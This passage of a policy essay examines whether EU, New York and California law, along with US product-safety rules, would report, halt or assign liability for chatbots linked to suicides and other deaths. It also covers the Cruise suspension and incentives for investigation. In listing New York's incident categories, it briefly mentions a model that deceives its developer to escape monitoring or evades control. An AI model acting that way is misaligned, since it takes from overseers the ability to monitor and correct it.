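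The AI Office can at least request information from model providers. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these affected the EU and what they had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Those questions seem to be about hacking and loss of control, but the AI Office could ask similar ones about deaths.

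### When a European authority can withdraw a system

An authority can order a halt even if there has been no report or death. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers people's health or safety, it must evaluate the system. If it finds that the system breaks the Act, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. The AI Office is the responsible authority for ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its underlying model. Most of these enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates*.

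It is hard to find a rule that a dangerous chatbot breaks. The most likely are the Act's bans on manipulating people and on exploiting vulnerabilities such as age, in force since February 2025. They apply if a system distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An authority could therefore act before anyone died, but it would have to show manipulation or exploitation. A chatbot that gives a confident wrong answer about pills may not be manipulating or exploiting anyone.

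Under the EU's AI Act, an authority can order measures against a high-risk system that is dangerous even though it complies with every rule. The Act gives no such power over ordinary chatbots. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation may cover them, since the AI Act's preamble describes it as a safety net for systems that aren't high-risk. The regulation lets authorities withdraw dangerous consumer products without proof of an injury, but it applies to "items", and lawyers disagree about whether that includes software with no physical product.

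The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups urged the Commission to do so if necessary. The groups were worried about cyberattacks and loss of control. Withdrawing a whole model over a few suicides would cut off many products that had nothing to do with the deaths.

### One suicide under California's and New York's laws

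California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the developers of the most powerful models. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a much-amended version in March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original set its mass-harm threshold at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out. Their deadlines still differ:

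| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after concluding, or having facts to support a reasonable belief, that it occurred |
| If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Mass-harm threshold | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | The same |

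Suppose a chatbot encourages a user's suicide. The amended New York act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a death or injury results. Nobody has done that here.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises. One suicide is far below the threshold. The model must also have helped to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or something like murder without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
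3. The developer loses control of the model and this causes a death or injury. One death is enough, but the act doesn't define loss of control. A chatbot that breaks its developer's rules is arguably out of control, but the company can still change it or switch it off, so the argument seems weak.
4. The model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This requires no death, but a chatbot that flatters a user isn't deceiving its developer.

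The suicide is therefore almost certainly not reportable, and the same should be true in California, whose list is nearly identical. Even if a chatbot caused 1,000 more suicides a year, neither law would require a report, because each death would be a separate incident. The Florida State University shooting, with eight people killed or wounded, would also fall below the threshold.

Neither law lets officials halt a model after an incident. In New York, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework. If the framework includes a promise to pause, the state can enforce that promise. But the developer can remove it, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. The closest provision to a halt bars a large developer from operating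 a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement.

Another California law, SB 243, has since January 2026 barred operators from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services. This requirement doesn't depend on whether anyone has died, so an operator with a protocol can keep its chatbot running however many deaths families link to it. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they refer users to crisis services, but they don't have to report how many users die.

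### Acting on a hazard before anyone is hurt

American consumer product law sets a much lower threshold. A manufacturer must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard, even if nobody has been injured. If the manufacturer isn't sure, it normally gets ten working days to investigate. After that, the commission treats the manufacturer as knowing whatever a diligent investigation would have found.

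Peloton paid a penalty of about $19 million in 2023 for taking too long to report a treadmill hazard to the commission. It began receiving reports in 2018 of people, pets and objects being pulled under the back of the treadmill. By the time it told the commission, it had more than 150 such reports, including 13 injuries and the death of a child. The violation was the delay, so the commission didn't have to prove that earlier reporting would have saved the child.

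Another rule requires a manufacturer to tell the regulator when at least three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries from one model of a product end in a settlement or a win for the plaintiff within a set two-year period. This would reduce the problem of settlements ending cases before anyone has made a finding, because the regulator would still learn about those cases.

These rules probably don't cover chatbots, because the statute applies to "articles" that people buy or use. They also fit physical products better. An engineer can say that a treadmill's design could trap a child, whereas it is hard to say which of a chatbot's behaviors are defects. Encouraging suicide is plainly a defect, but no longer suggesting a crisis line after a user declines once may not be.

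### The Cruise suspension

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, with immediate effect. It said, among other grounds, that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, the day after the crash Cruise showed officials a video that ended when the taxi first stopped, and the officials learned about the dragging from another agency.

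Cruise replied that it had shown them the whole video. In January 2024, a law firm hired by the company concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video but ran into connection problems, and that those who knew about the dragging had not mentioned it. The firm did not find that they had intended to deceive the regulators. But later that year, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

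A regulator can be justified in halting a system because the company withheld information, even if that information has nothing to do with the cause of the crash. A regulator that can't trust the company's account can't estimate how likely the cars are to injure someone else. Companies are more likely to hide bad news than good, so concealment is some evidence of danger. The usual reason for leaving a system running during an inquiry is also weaker if the company controls the evidence and may not hand it over.

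The department could act this quickly because driverless cars need a permit in California. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to satisfy the department before it could start again. Two days after the suspension, Cruise took its driverless cars off the road across the country, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business. Chatbots need no permit, so a regulator that wants to halt one usually has to justify the halt first.

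### Presumptions in the EU's new liability law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, and families can claim for a death without proving that the company was careless. They still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the death. But once they have made their claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume some of the rest:

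| The court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The company fails to disclose the evidence, the product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm |
| A causal link | The product is defective, and the harm is of a kind typically consistent with the defect |
| Either or both | Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, for example because the technology is so complex, and the family shows that the defect or the link is likely |

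The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose a woman in Europe stops her epilepsy medicine on the advice of a chatbot released in 2027, and dies as Bowen Wan did. If the probability of causation were 43 per cent, as in one version of the earlier calculation, her family would lose under an ordinary "more likely than not" test. Under the directive, the court would presume the link if it found the chatbot defective and accepted that such deaths are typical of stopping the medicine. The company would then have to show that she would have stopped anyway. It probably couldn't, so the family would win on the same evidence.

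The second presumption is harder to apply to a suicide, because a court would have to accept that suicide is typically consistent with a defect such as a chatbot agreeing too readily with its users. That is close to the unsettled question of general causation. The third presumption may help more in countries such as Germany, where civil courts normally require near certainty, because the family would only have to show that the link was likely.

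Companies can also argue that a chatbot's reply is information, which the directive's preamble excludes from its definition of a product. This defence could defeat many of these claims. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper that had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. Families can answer that a chatbot's reply, unlike a fixed text written by a person, comes from software the company designed. The families' argument seems stronger, but no ruling has settled the question.

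A regulator deciding whether to halt a system shouldn't treat a cause presumed under the directive as evidence that the system caused the death. The presumption makes the company pay compensation when the cause can't be known, but it has no bearing on how likely another user is to die.

The directive may discourage early halts, because courts can take a recall into account when deciding whether a product was defective. A company that suspends a feature after a death could help the family argue that the feature was defective. American federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later safety measures to prove a defect. California's state courts, where families have filed many of the chatbot suits, allow such evidence in claims that don't require proof of carelessness, following *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974).

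### The advantage of not investigating

A rule that halts a system after a certain number of attributed deaths gives the operator a reason not to attribute any. Suppose a regulator selects 100 linked deaths for each of two chatbots and will suspend a chatbot's companion mode if the count of attributed deaths reaches 20. A careful investigation would attribute 10 deaths to chatbot A and 40 to chatbot B. Here is what the regulator would count under two rules:

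| | A investigates | A doesn't | B investigates | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninvestigated deaths count for nothing | 10 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Each uninvestigated death counts as a quarter | 10 | 25 | 40 | 25 |

Under the first rule, neither company gains by investigating, and the more dangerous chatbot stays on. Under the second, A's maker has to investigate to keep companion mode running, and B's maker loses companion mode whether or not it investigates. The second rule removes the advantage of leaving the question open without presuming that the chatbot caused every death.

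Counting each uninvestigated death as a quarter is arbitrary, and the result depends on that fraction. If each counted as a tenth, B's maker could again avoid a suspension by not investigating. If each counted in full, many companies would pay for unnecessary investigations. A company that controlled its own investigation might also find 15 attributable deaths where an outsider would find 40, so the rule works only if somebody else investigates or at least checks the results.

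Companies do have some reasons to investigate under current law. A jury may award punitive damages if a lawsuit shows that a company ignored warnings. An investigation can also clear the product. But a company's lawyers may prefer that nobody write down a conclusion that a court could later order the company to disclose.

### Logs, investigators and the burden of proof

Preserving evidence is the least controversial remedy. A rule could require a company that learns of a death linked to its system to keep the user's conversations, records of what its monitoring flagged, and a working copy of the model version involved. The company could still withdraw that version from users, because the preserved copy is enough for investigators. Storing this evidence costs little and doesn't require anyone to decide who was at fault.

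The privacy problem depends on how much a company has to keep. In May 2025 a federal court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered it to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected that this overrode the choices of a huge number of people who had nothing to do with the case. The obligation ended that September. An order covering only the accounts of people who had died would affect far fewer users, although their conversations may contain secrets about friends and relatives. An independent custodian could keep these conversations sealed until an investigator or a court showed a need for them.

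Narrow preservation would not show whether the bad replies were unusual. For that, investigators would also need a random sample of other distressed users' conversations, with names removed. In the same copyright case, the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations, so large samples are feasible. But removing names may not protect users' privacy, because people in distress often describe their lives in detail.

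The US National Transportation Safety Board is a model for independent investigation. It looks for the cause of a plane crash and recommends changes, and federal law bars plaintiffs from using its reports as evidence in suits for damages. This makes it easier for airlines and manufacturers to cooperate. A similar board for AI could tell a regulator that a chatbot probably contributed to a death without deciding who pays. Families might resent being unable to use the board's conclusions in court, but they could still use the underlying logs.

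There could be about 2,000 suicides a week among a popular chatbot's users, too many for such a board to investigate. It could instead examine a few hundred deaths chosen at random from coroners' files, whether or not anyone had blamed a chatbot. If 40 of 400 people had discussed suicide with a chatbot in their last month, the true share would probably be between 7 and 13 per cent. This wouldn't show that chatbots caused any of the deaths, but the sample would include families who never went to a journalist or a lawyer. Some families would refuse access, and the board would have to check whether they differed from those who agreed.

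Shifting the burden of proof is the strongest remedy and the riskiest. By the rough estimate made earlier, about 160 people a year could die within a week of getting a seriously bad reply from a chatbot purely by coincidence. If a bad reply were enough to presume causation, all their families could bring claims, even if the chatbot had caused none of the deaths. If the same presumption triggered a halt, every widely used chatbot would have to be shut down.

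A narrower rule would avoid much of this by shifting the burden of proof to the company only if it had destroyed evidence, refused access or ignored a fault found in its own tests. Unfounded claims would rarely meet those conditions, and a company could avoid the burden by behaving properly. The Product Liability Directive already shifts the burden to a company that fails to disclose evidence. A regulator could apply the same principle to halts by suspending companion mode for minors until the company handed over the records it had withheld.
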